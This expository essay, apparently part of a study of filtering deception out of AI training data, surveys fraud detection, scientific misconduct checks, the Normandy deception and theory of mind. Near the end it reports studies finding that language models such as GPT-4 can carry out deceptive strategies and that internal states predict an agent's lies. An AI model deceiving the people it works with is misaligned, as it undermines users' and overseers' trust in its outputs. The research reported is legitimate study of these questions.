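In many collections of numbers, such as the populations of towns, more of the numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the share that begin with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

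Steady growth produces this pattern. If a firm's sales grow by 10% a year, they take 7.3 years to go from £1 million to £2 million, but only 1.1 years to go from £9 million to £10 million. Growing from £1 million to £10 million takes 24.2 years, and the sales figure begins with a 1 for 30.1% of that time. Berger and Hill (2019), in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*, warn that no simple argument explains all the other places where the law appears, but they describe some general conditions that lead to it. Multiplying many independent random numbers together brings the result closer to the law, and so does pooling data from many sources, provided the choice of sources doesn't favour any particular scale.

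Plenty of honest data don't follow Benford's law. Adult heights in centimetres nearly all begin with 1, and lottery numbers are as likely to begin with 9 as with 1. After the 2020 US election, a Reuters fact check and a popular video wrongly said that data must span several orders of magnitude to follow the law. Hill (2020) proves in *A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law* that one order of magnitude is enough. Numbers between 100 and 1,000 can follow the law exactly, though the slightly narrower range from 100 to 999 is too small.

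Suppose an auditor finds that 140 of 1,000 payments begin with a 4, where Benford's law predicts 97. Chance would almost never produce so many. Perhaps payments of £5,000 or more need a second signature, and somebody is inventing bills for £4,900. Or perhaps the company rents 43 shops at £4,500 each. The auditor can't tell which from the digits alone, and has to check the invoices.

A poor fit to Benford's law may not even be grounds for suspecting a single company's published accounts. Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez (2025), in *Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy*, found that ordinary accounts fit the law much less well than earlier work had reported. They also showed that manipulation can worsen the fit, improve it or leave it unchanged. For example, raising a profit from £1.99 million to £2 million changes its first digit, but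 the much larger increase from £2 million to £2.9 million doesn't.

The law itself is pure mathematics and would remain after any of the four removals, unless a textbook illustrated it with fraud. Its use in auditing counts as applied, because typing errors and faulty software also disturb digits.

### A score for manipulated profits

A company that invents sales has no customers to collect the money from, so its unpaid bills grow faster than its sales. Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, combined this sign with seven others into a single number, the M-score:

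M = −4.84 + 0.92 DSRI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI + 0.892 SGI + 0.115 DEPI − 0.172 SGAI + 4.679 TATA − 0.327 LVGI

Seven of the eight measures compare this year with last year and equal 1 if nothing has changed. DSRI tracks customers' unpaid bills relative to sales, and SGI tracks sales. The other five rise when profit margins shrink (GMI), when hard-to-value assets make up a larger share of the total (AQI), when the firm writes off its equipment more slowly (DEPI), when overheads grow relative to sales (SGAI) and when debt grows relative to assets (LVGI). The eighth measure, TATA, is the part of profit that hasn't arrived as cash, as a share of assets.

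A firm with no changes and no such paper profit scores −2.48. If its sales rise by 40% and the bills its customers have yet to pay rise by 50% relative to sales, the score goes up by 0.4 × 0.892 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.82, to −1.66. The model would flag the firm because its score is above the usual cut-off of −1.78. According to the CFA Institute, that cut-off corresponds to a probability of manipulation of only about 4%. The threshold is this low because missing a fraud costs an investor far more than wrongly avoiding an honest company. The firm may well be honest, since a growing business often gives new customers longer to pay.

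Beneish estimated the weights from 74 American companies that had manipulated their earnings and 2,332 that, as far as anyone knew, had not. *Predicting financial statement manipulation in South Africa* (2023) collects the results of this and later tests:

| Test | Manipulators caught | Other firms cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Beneish's original sample | 76% | 82.5% |
| Firms Beneish held back for testing | 56.1% | 90.9% |
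| US firms, 1993–2010 | 71% | – |
| US firms, 1979–2016 | 23.2% | – |
| Chinese listed firms | 29.6% | – |

The two later American samples overlap by 18 years, so much of the difference probably comes from which cases the researchers counted as manipulation and how they applied the score, rather than from fraudsters learning to beat it.

The South African study had only 23 manipulated sets of accounts, and the score did poorly on them. The firms it wrongly flagged had bent the accounting rules at least as much as the known manipulators. These firms had either stayed just within the rules or escaped detection.

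Beneish's score flagged Enron before it collapsed, according to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, where he teaches. Auditors were still reluctant to use it because their lawyers worried about accusing honest clients. Newer models catch nearly twice as many frauds but raise far more false alarms, which usually outnumber correct ones when the target is rare. In the school's example of 10,000 companies, 60 of them fraudulent, the newer models would catch 42 frauds and flag 3,976 honest firms.

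### Numbers that no experiment could produce

Some checks on scientific papers need only arithmetic. Suppose that 25 people rate something from 1 to 7 in whole numbers. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. If a paper reports a mean of 3.47, the total would have to be

3.47 × 25 = 86.75,

which is impossible. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48. This is the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". With 25 people, only a quarter of all two-decimal endings are possible, so a made-up mean has about a one-in-four chance of passing. With 100 people or more, every ending is possible and the test is useless.

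*The GRIM Test* looked for impossible means in 260 psychology articles. Of the 71 that it could check, 36 contained at least one and 16 contained several. The researchers asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets. All nine confirmed an error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. An impossible mean isn't proof of invented data, because a typing slip or an unreported missing answer can also produce one. The test would therefore be worth teaching even if nobody ever cheated.

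Other checks depend on guessing how someone would have made the numbers up. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada examined a well-known study of honesty, in which customers of a car insurer had reported their mileage. Real mileage bunches around typical values, with a few people driving very long distances. In the study's data, every distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further. Many of the customers' first readings were round numbers, as you would expect from people filling in a form, but the second readings showed no sign of rounding. A spreadsheet's random-number function would produce both patterns, and the journal retracted the paper. A model with no concept of fabrication could have detected the missing round numbers, but it would then have had to search for an honest cause, which may not exist.

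False data is much easier to detect with the raw records. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screened clinical trials for the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported in 2021 that he had found false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had individual patients' data, and in 2% of the 373 for which he didn't. The editors had asked for some of this data because they were already suspicious, so 44% is not the rate for trials in general, but 2% is surely an underestimate for the trials without patient data.

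### Copied pictures and papers for sale

Biologists publish photographs as evidence, and some of these appear twice, labelled as different experiments. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, and two colleagues checked 20,621 papers by eye and reported in 2016 that 3.8% had problems of this kind. At least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Pasting the wrong file into a figure is an easy mistake, but a duplicate is less likely to be accidental if it has also been rotated, flipped and cropped.

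Paper mills are businesses that sell authorship of papers, many of them fabricated. Some try to get past plagiarism checks by running copied text through software that swaps words for synonyms, which turns "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". Readers who search for such phrases have found thousands of suspect papers. Anyone would find the phrases odd, but it takes some knowledge of plagiarism to see why they appear in a cancer paper.

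Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature took about 15 years to double. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, they found that 45 editors had handled 1.3% of all articles but about 30% of the retracted ones. In early 2026, Baptiste Scancar, Adrian Barnett and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that a classifier trained on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles had flagged roughly 10% of 2.6 million cancer papers. The classifier detects resemblance to known paper-mill articles and raises some false alarms, so the flagged papers are worth checking, but the 10% is not a measured rate of fraud.

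Removing lies from the corpus should include removing fabricated papers, but most of them read like ordinary science, and a filter that wasn't trained on labelled examples would have little to identify them by.

### Blinding and placebos

In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. This guards mostly against honest bias rather than cheating. Patients who expect to improve often report improvement, and a doctor who believes in a drug may sincerely read a borderline scan as better.

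Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions to which they didn't know the answer, and Hans could no longer answer. The horse had been reading tiny movements that the questioners made without realising it. Blinding the questioners revealed an error that the search for deliberate deception had missed.

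Blinding is at most an application of knowledge about deception, and someone could still explain it using a body of texts with all the deceivers removed. A placebo in a trial does not usually deceive anyone, because the patients have agreed not to know which pill they are taking. A doctor who prescribes a sugar pill as a powerful medicine is deceiving the patient, but that is a different practice from running a blinded trial.

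Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random and hide each assignment until the patient is enrolled, largely to prevent cheating. In the 1990s the epidemiologist Kenneth Schulz described staff who held sealed envelopes up to the light so they could steer particular patients to a particular treatment. They may have meant well, but if the healthier patients get the new drug, it will look better than it is. The need for opaque envelopes and central telephone lines is clear only once you know that people do this.

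### Patients who pretend

Some people fake or exaggerate an illness to get compensation, drugs or a lighter sentence. People are generally poor at spotting lies, so doctors can't rely on their impressions to detect this. They use tests that a faker is likely to fail in a way that suggests faking.

In one common memory test, a person sees 50 drawings, then sees each again beside a new one and says which of the two they have seen before. Someone who remembered nothing would guess and get about 25 right. They would get 15 or fewer right about once in 300 attempts. A person with a score that low has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

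Few people fake this clumsily. The test is useful mainly because it looks hard but is easy, and even most people with brain injuries score 45 or more. Someone who scores 35 may be imitating what they think memory loss is like, though severe dementia can also produce such a score. Psychologists set these cut-offs partly by asking healthy volunteers to fake memory loss, so the test depends on examples of deception as well as on the idea of it.

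Physical signs can also make an honest patient look deceptive. Hoover's test is positive when a patient who can't push a weak leg down on request pushes it down without thinking while lifting the other leg. This shows that the leg works, but not that the patient is lying, because people with functional neurological disorder have the same sign and aren't pretending. A doctor who knew only about deception would mistake these patients for liars and harm them.

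### Can honest records teach anyone to detect fraud?

Anomaly detection learns what ordinary records look like and flags whatever doesn't fit. It needs no examples of fraud, so in principle a model could learn it from a corpus without any. The alternative is to train on records that investigators have already labelled as fraudulent or honest.

Labels that mark past cases as fraudulent or honest have serious drawbacks. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust inference under Benford's law* that in European customs data, known violations are very rare, most supposedly honest declarations have never been investigated, and final court judgments can arrive after fraudsters have changed their methods. They think the most effective approach in customs is to treat illegal declarations as anomalies.

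Labels usually help when researchers compare the two approaches directly. *Compared to What?* tested a measure based on Benford's law, which needs no labels, against the F-score, which is related to the M-score and was fitted to known accounting violations. The F-score was better at predicting serious misstatements, and so was flagging companies whose sales had grown fast. Flagging fast growth needs no labels either, but someone has to know that inflating sales is a common way to cheat. ADBench, a 2022 comparison of 30 methods on 57 data sets, found that with labels for just 1% of the anomalies, most methods that could use them beat the best method that had none. Few of those data sets concerned fraud, though, and most anomalies aren't caused by people trying to avoid detection.

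*Using Machine Learning to Detect Financial Statement Fraud* (2025) describes a model trained on a balanced sample of accounts labelled fraudulent or honest. It caught 82% of the fraudulent accounts and cleared 90% of the honest ones. If those rates held for the 10,000 companies in the Kelley School's example, the model would catch about 49 of the 60 frauds and wrongly flag about 1,000 firms, a quarter as many as the models in that example.

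A language model can read about fraud in training and still struggle to find it. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) gave models real company filings and asked them to find the true source of reported profits, spot misleading explanations and name the type of fraud. The models struggled to combine the figures with the explanations, and larger models weren't consistently better. The test covered open models of up to 32 billion parameters and some GPT and DeepSeek models, so the strongest current systems may do better.

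Anomaly detection is hardest when the fraudster knows what normal data look like. Kazemitabar (2021), in *Double-Crossing Benford's Law*, considers a fraudster who alters a list of numbers so that it still fits the law. Barabesi and colleagues worked out how to catch a simple version of this manipulation, in which the forger gets the first digits right and makes up the rest. In genuine Benford data, a number that begins with 1 is nearly twice as likely to continue with a 0 (13.8%) as with a 9 (7.4%). A forger who picks the later digits evenly will use each 10% of the time.

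The tests developed by Barabesi and colleagues detect this kind of mismatch. They don't require labelled examples of fraud, but designing them required first imagining how someone would forge the numbers. When the team applied them to traders already under suspicion in one EU country, the tests flagged declarations whose first digits fitted Benford's law. Only an inspection could show whether the traders had made up the figures.

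## How much of military and intelligence history turns on deception?

Troop numbers, supplies, weapons and terrain decide most battles, and a historian can explain their part without mentioning deception. But commanders also act on what they believe about the enemy, and sometimes the enemy has worked hard to mislead them. The Allied deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944 is among the best documented examples.

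### Patton's imaginary army

In early 1944 the Germans expected an invasion of France but didn't know where it would come. Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the landing forces, had 37 divisions against about 60 German ones. He could probably get ashore, but the Germans might then send their reserves to the beaches before he had built up his forces. The Allies launched Operation Fortitude to keep those reserves away by feigning threats to Norway, in its northern half, and to the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, in its southern half.

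Under an early draft of the deception plan, the Germans were to believe that the Allies would attack Calais in July, a little later than the real landing. David Strangeways, the head of Montgomery's deception staff, saw that once the Allies landed in June, the Germans would realise they had several weeks to defeat them and get back to Calais. He tore up the plan at a meeting and wrote another. In his version, Normandy was the diversion, and the main attack would follow at Calais some weeks later. A German general who believed this would keep his troops at Calais even after the Allies had landed in Normandy.

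The story needed a second army, so Strangeways used the First US Army Group, a headquarters that existed mostly on paper and that the Germans already knew about from intercepted radio messages. The planners gave it both real and invented units and put General George Patton, whom the Germans respected, in command.

British intelligence had caught German spies and turned many of them into double agents. Juan Pujol García, codenamed Garbo, had volunteered for the role and claimed to run a network of 27 agents, none of whom existed. A stolen invasion plan would have looked suspicious, so the double agents instead reported shoulder badges and vehicle markings, and left the Germans to conclude that the strongest force was in south-east England. Much of what they reported from elsewhere was true. Operators imitated the radio traffic of a moving army.

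Dummy tanks mattered less than people often think. Strangeways thought large displays of them were a waste of effort because German planes could no longer photograph England freely. The Allies did put out dummy landing craft made of wood and canvas, which were so light that the wind flipped some over.

### Would the Germans have stayed at Calais anyway?

According to *Assault on Fortress Europe* (2020), the Allies landed 180,000 troops by the end of the first day and 875,000 by the end of the month. In *Stratagem* (1969), Whaley calculated that only three understrength German divisions were in Normandy to meet the first eight Allied divisions, while 19 German divisions waited near Calais for 66 days, until 11 August.

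There is direct evidence that the false reports reached the people who made these decisions. *Fortitude South*, an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin, notes that Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports in meetings with the head of the high command. The Allies could also check the deception's progress by reading German messages. Roger Hesketh, who helped run the deception and later wrote its history, credited a warning from Garbo on 9 June with stopping an armoured division on its way to Normandy.

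Other historians, including Mary Kathryn Barbier in *D-Day Deception* (2007), think Fortitude's part in the success of the landings has been exaggerated. The Germans had their own reasons to expect an attack at Calais, which offers the shortest crossing and the quickest route to Germany, and they had already fortified it heavily. Hitler also suspected Normandy and reinforced it in May. Many of the divisions at Calais had little transport, and Allied bombing had wrecked the railways and bridges they would have needed, so some would have reached Normandy late even if their commanders had known the truth.

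These objections are strongest for the months before the landing, when Fortitude mostly confirmed what the Germans already thought, and weaker for the period after it. By mid-June the Allies had an enormous force ashore in Normandy, which should have made a second invasion seem less likely, yet the Germans kept waiting for one. Bombed bridges can explain why German divisions moved slowly, but not why commanders wanted to hold them back.

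### Whaley's 168 battles

One campaign isn't enough to judge how often deception matters. Whaley, a political scientist at MIT, compiled data on 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. He tried to include every case of surprise or deception at the strategic level, meaning the opening of a war, a campaign or a major battle, and found 68. He added 47 examples from smaller operations and 53 battles with neither surprise nor deception.

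He coded deception by what the attacker intended and surprise by what the victim failed to predict, so an attack could involve either one without the other. He scored surprise from 0 to 5 by counting what the victim got wrong about whether an attack would come, where, when, how strong it would be, and in what style. He scored deception by the number of kinds of ruse used, such as feints, false radio traffic and planted rumours. He measured outcomes by comparing each side's casualties and assessing how far the attackers had achieved their aims.

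Of the 67 strategic cases in Whaley's main tables (he added one more too late to count), 49 involved both deception and surprise, 11 surprise alone and 7 deception alone. Surprise was thus present in 49 of the 56 cases involving deception, or 88%. Whaley attributed at most 4 of 61 strategic surprises mainly to good security, because large preparations nearly always leak.

Surprise also went with lopsided casualties, especially when the attacker had used deception. These averages leave out the most extreme tenth of the cases:

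| | Battles | Enemy casualties for each one of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

Whaley found that 60% of attacks without surprise ended in defeat for the attacker, compared with 2% of those in which the victim was wrong in at least three of the five ways.

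### Why the percentages are too good

Whaley warned that his battles were not a statistical sample and that his figures could not prove cause. Across all his cases, attackers achieved surprise in 74 of 84 battles with deception (88%) and in 30 of 83 without it (36%). But the second figure depends heavily on his selection, because he picked 53 of those 83 battles on the grounds that the attackers did not achieve surprise. If he had picked 10 such battles, the figure would be 75%, and deception would seem to make little difference. If he had picked 530, it would be 5%. He chose the 53 to give the sharpest possible contrast, so the 60% rate of defeat also reflects his choice.

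He also didn't search all the battles equally hard. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explained that about halfway through he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This was sensible, but it made deception easier to find in the battles that had surprise. The scientists in the previous section would have wanted someone to look for deception without knowing how each battle turned out.

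Whaley's sources had their own bias. In 1946 the British government told its official historians to avoid nearly all aspects of intelligence, and British publishers and editors had a near-monopoly on the early memoirs of German intelligence officers. Whaley worked before governments opened most of their files on deception. Officers like to write about tricks that worked, and a trick that nobody noticed may leave no trace in the enemy's records, so the 88% is probably too high.

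In Whaley's data, attacks that began on a Friday also achieved surprise 12 times out of 14, almost the same rate as attacks with deception. Whaley had no explanation for this pattern, and nobody should act on it. The case for deception is stronger because documents such as Rundstedt's reports show how it worked, but that evidence comes from individual campaigns, not from the percentages.

Whaley's estimate of how many German troops deception tied down calls for the same caution. He counted in division-years (one division kept in the wrong place for a year) and got 74 from 1943 onwards, about 10% of the German army's total. Thirty of these come from a 1943 hoax called Cockade, but its main feint failed to draw out the German air force, and Germany needed troops to hold France anyway. Another 20 come from the Balkans, where Whaley couldn't tell whether the British had intended to deceive anyone.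 That leaves 24 for the threat to Norway, about 3% of the army's total. The delay at Calais adds only 3.4, although Germany lacked those divisions in the place and the weeks it most needed them.

Measured by number of operations, deception accounts for little of military history. Whaley's cases of strategic deception average about two per year of war, among a very large number of other operations. He thought most of these cases were major turning points, though an attack that goes unusually well is more likely to become one.

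### What the manuals teach

Sun Tzu's line that "all warfare is based on deception" is therefore an exaggeration, but armies do teach deception. The Soviet term *maskirovka* covers camouflage, decoys and false information. American joint doctrine describes military deception as misleading enemy decision-makers so that they take, or fail to take, a specific action, and NATO doctrine is similar. Strangeways made the same point when he complained that the first Fortitude plan gave the Germans false information but no reason to stay put.

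The US Army also teaches Magruder's principle, which holds that it is easier to strengthen a belief than to change one. In 110 of 131 historical cases (84%), planners had built the deception around what the enemy already thought. *Deception Plan Bodyguard*, a US military paper on the wider plan that included Fortitude, makes the bolder claim that commanders can sometimes design an operation whose success depends on the deception working.

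Law also has to define deception, because the rules of war permit some kinds and forbid others. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, soldiers may use decoys and false information, but may not pretend to surrender in order to kill.

### Three reports from the same liar

An intelligence analyst has to decide how much a report is worth. Suppose a German analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the target is Calais and a 40% chance that it is Normandy. An agent then reports a large army in Kent. If such a report is nine times as likely when the target is Calais, then

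odds after = odds before × 9 = 1.5 × 9 = 13.5,

which is a 93% chance of Calais. Three independent reports of the same kind would multiply the odds by 9 three times and raise the chance to 99.9%.

But if the British control all three agents and would have them report that army whatever the target, the reports are equally likely either way, so the analyst should multiply by 1 and stay at 60%. If he knew that the agents were false, he could also ask why the British wanted him to look at Kent. The arithmetic would be the same in a world without deceivers, but an analyst there would never have a reason to suspect that someone else was dictating all three agents' reports.

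In her 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the United States missed the real warnings (signals) because they were lost among irrelevant information (noise). Whaley objected that analysts who treat misleading information as noise are easy to manipulate, because they assume it has no purpose. He noticed that analysts who spotted a dummy tank took it off the map, and suggested that they map the dummies too, since the pattern might show what the enemy wanted them to believe.

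Suspicion isn't enough by itself. In ten of Whaley's cases, the victim got hold of detailed documents about the attacker's plans. Victims believed all five sets that were planted and dismissed four of the five that were genuine, which is worse than chance. Honest changes of plan also helped attackers. In at least five cases, the attacker postponed the attack, so a true warning looked like a false alarm and its source lost credibility just before it mattered. People could still learn about this problem from a corpus without deceivers.

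### Newspapers with the wrong address

States deceive civilians as well as generals. Much propaganda works through selection or sheer volume and doesn't need people to believe anything false, but disinformation does. Civilian and military targets can overlap, as when Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, used the German press and radio in at least two military deceptions. Whaley thought a government could do this only occasionally, because people stop trusting a source that is often caught lying.

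Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that researchers exposed in 2022, got around this by posing as trusted newspapers, much as the sender of the false timber invoice posed as a supplier. Its operators copied the websites of newspapers such as *The Guardian* and *Bild*, registered similar web addresses, and published invented articles there, many of them meant to weaken support for Ukraine. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web addresses linked to the campaign and published an affidavit that attributed it to Russian companies working under the direction of the president's office.

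Showing that this campaign took place is much easier than showing that it changed anyone's mind. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied leaked files from one of the contractors, concluded that the campaign got its biggest boost from anxious Western coverage. The contractor also had an obvious reason to exaggerate its success to the people paying it.

Lies removal should delete the fake articles and keep the affidavit. A filter based on layout and tone would probably keep both, because the operators had copied these features from real newspapers.

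### Normandy with the deception taken out

Here is a short account of the landings, written for the purpose with Whaley's figures for the German divisions:

On 6 June 1944 the Allies landed in Normandy, where three weak German divisions faced them. Germany kept 19 more near Calais until 11 August, because its commanders expected General Patton to land there with a second army. The Allies had largely invented that army, using British-run agents and false radio traffic. By the end of June the Allies had 875,000 troops ashore.

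And here it is after full removal, if the filter can cut parts of sentences:

On 6 June 1944 the Allies landed in Normandy, where three weak German divisions faced them. Germany kept 19 more divisions near Calais until 11 August. By the end of June the Allies had 875,000 troops ashore.

The second version keeps the dates and numbers, and every statement in it is as accurate as in the first, but the German decision no longer makes sense. A reader would look for another reason and might settle on bombed railways, lack of fuel or stupidity. The first two played some part, which makes the mistake harder to notice. A model trained on thousands of accounts like this one could learn that German generals were slow to react, and would then be wrong about what they might have done with better information.

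Methods removal would do less harm here. It would cut the sentence about agents and radio traffic but could keep the one about Patton, so the text would still explain why the Germans waited. But they would seem to have made an honest mistake, and the model would not learn that the British had spent months encouraging it. Lies removal would keep the whole paragraph and delete Garbo's original messages if they were in the corpus without a label. AI-only removal would change nothing.

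Losing the cause of an event is often more serious than losing a single fact about it. Without material on deception, the corpus would still give the date of the Normandy landings in pages about tides, tanks and war cemeteries, but it would no longer explain why German forces waited at Calais. Some of the remaining facts would look very odd. For example, the corpus might still record that in 1944 Germany awarded Juan Pujol García the Iron Cross and Britain made him an MBE, but not explain how one man had earned both.

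## Can minds and stories be understood without lies?

To explain why German commanders kept 19 divisions near Calais, you have to know what they wrongly believed. The same is true of explaining why a man is waiting for a bus on a route that closed yesterday. Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe, want and know, and to predict how they will act as a result, theory of mind. A language model needs something similar to predict almost any text about people. If models could learn it only from accounts of deception, removing those accounts from the training data would harm their general ability far more than removing any single field.

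### Maxi's chocolate and Sally's marble

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested children with a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The children had to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. A child who thinks only about where the chocolate is will say the drawer. To answer correctly, a child has to keep track of both where the chocolate is and where Maxi thinks it is.

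According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the children aged three to four got two such stories right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used a version with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. Of 27 typically developing children, with an average age of nearly four and a half, 23 correctly said that Sally would look in the basket. Of 20 autistic children, who had a higher average mental age, 16 pointed to where the marble really was. A child who fails the task may still understand that beliefs can be false, because, as Bloom and German (2000) point out, the child also has to follow two characters, work out what Sally could not have seen, and remember where the marble used to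 be.

Maxi's mother isn't trying to fool him. Anne's motive is less clear. She hides the marble in her own box, and the 1985 paper gives no reason. Uta Frith, who co-wrote the paper, calls her "naughty Anne" in a talk for ACAMH Learn, which suggests a trick. But Sally will look in the basket whether Anne is stealing the marble or tidying up. A false belief requires only that someone misses a change, so the task depends on deception in the applied sense at most.

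Wimmer and Perner were still interested in deception. The full title of their paper ends with "young children's understanding of deception", and in their stories the hero then wanted either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard, so he should send a rival to the drawer, where it actually is, making his lie true by accident. Children who had passed the first question also got this right 85% of the time. A document filter set to full removal would delete the whole paper, including the part with no deceiver.

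Later researchers sometimes told children that someone had moved the object to trick the hero. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies and found that this made the task easier. A trick multiplied the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), by 1.9. At 44 months, children are right about half the time without a trick, so their odds are 1. With a trick, the odds become 1.9 and the share of correct answers is

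1.9 / (1 + 1.9) = 66%.

But the share rose just as much when the children moved the object themselves (66%), and slightly more when someone had eaten the chocolate (68%). The youngest children did no better than chance with any of these changes. A trick probably helps by drawing attention to what the hero thinks, which other changes to the story can also do.

### Does lying teach children about minds?

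Children who are better at theory of mind also lie somewhat more. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23. Squaring this shows that each ability accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The link was strongest for keeping up a lie under further questioning, which requires remembering what the listener now believes. Some studies find a stronger link, such as *Influence of false beliefs and empathy on white lies among children*, where the correlation between white lies and false-belief scores was 0.45 in typically developing children, or about 20% by the same calculation.

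A correlation can't show which ability comes first, or whether both improve just because children are learning to talk. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Understanding false beliefs did not predict how much the children's lying developed, but simpler kinds of understanding did, such as knowing that someone who hasn't looked inside a box doesn't know what is in it.

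Training experiments give better evidence of cause. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes one with 42 children of about three. In a hiding game, they could win a sweet only by pointing an adult to the wrong cup, and all 42 had told the truth ten times out of ten. Half of them then had six sessions of theory-of-mind training. In one exercise, which involved no lying, they discovered that a pencil box held something else and had to say what another person would expect to find in it. These children lied more afterwards than those who had practised other kinds of reasoning, and the difference lasted for a month.

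The reverse effect matters more for a deception-free corpus. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* reports an experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 42 children who had shown no ability to deceive played a similar game for four days. The researchers taught half of them to win by deceiving the adult, and only those children improved at theory of mind and self-control. So learning to deceive can improve a child's understanding of minds, but this doesn't show that the understanding depends on deception, since children also learned it from the pencil box. The experiment was small, and a cooperative game that required as much thought about a partner's beliefs might have worked equally well.

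The effects may also fade. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) had nine- and ten-year-olds discuss stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, jokes and bluffs. Two weeks later, these children were more likely than a control group to pretend to like a disappointing present, but six months later the difference had gone.

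Some deception appears too early to depend on understanding false beliefs. Scientific Frontline's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* (2026) reports that some babies deceive before their first birthday. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days*, most children just under three worked out, without being taught, how to win a hiding game by deceiving an adult. A child could learn that pointing to the empty cup wins the sweet without thinking about the adult's beliefs. Lying is therefore an imperfect sign of theory of mind, which may be one reason the correlations are small.

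### False beliefs, old photographs and Python

Language models also pass false-belief tests, though not always reliably. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, found that a series of open models had improved at reading comprehension without comparable gains in theory of mind. In another 2025 test, researchers searched for versions of the stories that would confuse a model, and GPT-4o's accuracy on these was only 9%. The models in both studies are now old, and adults also fail some altered versions.

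A model could pass these tests because it has read about Sally and Anne many times. To find out what happens inside a model, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared false-belief tasks with two tasks that involve no beliefs. One was about photographs. A picture of a ball in a basket still shows it there after the ball moves to a box. The other was about code in the programming language Python. If `a` is a list, `b = a` makes `b` a second name for it, so a later change to the list shows up under both names. But `b = a.copy()` gives `b` its own copy, which keeps the old values just as Maxi keeps his old belief.

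The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They replaced one head's output with its output from a matching prompt and measured how much the model's answer changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 1,920 heads, mostly the same heads mattered for all three tasks. The correlation was 0.90 between beliefs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. One group of heads detected that a belief, picture or variable no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer.

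The researchers then took the signal that marked a photograph as out of date and added it to 22 of these heads while the model read stories about beliefs. This shifted the model's answers slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On the code task, signals from beliefs and photographs had less than 40% of the effect of the signal from the code task itself. The model may also have some machinery that it uses only for beliefs.

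These results suggest that a model could learn much of what it needs for false-belief tasks from text without deceivers, such as software manuals and stories about people who arrive late. But they can't prove it, because the models in the experiment were trained on ordinary text containing many lies, and those lies may have helped these heads develop.

Sahin and colleagues did not test deception, and there is only indirect evidence that it uses the same machinery. Planning a lie does seem to require some idea of what the other person will believe. Thilo Hagendorff found in 2024 that GPT-4 could carry out simple deceptive strategies but an older GPT-3 model could not. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), nobody knows whether size, memorised text or training methods made the difference. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) found that changing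 what the recipient knew could change a model's preference for deceiving them, as one would expect if the model took that knowledge into account. The same experiments produced other behaviour that looked deceptive but had no such cause. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), a model's internal state before a decision helped predict whether it would deceive. This shows a correlation in one family of models, but not that the model represents anyone's beliefs. A more direct test would be to switch off the heads that track false beliefs and see whether the model gets worse at lying.

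### Why people are bad at spotting lies

In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments in which nearly 25,000 people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

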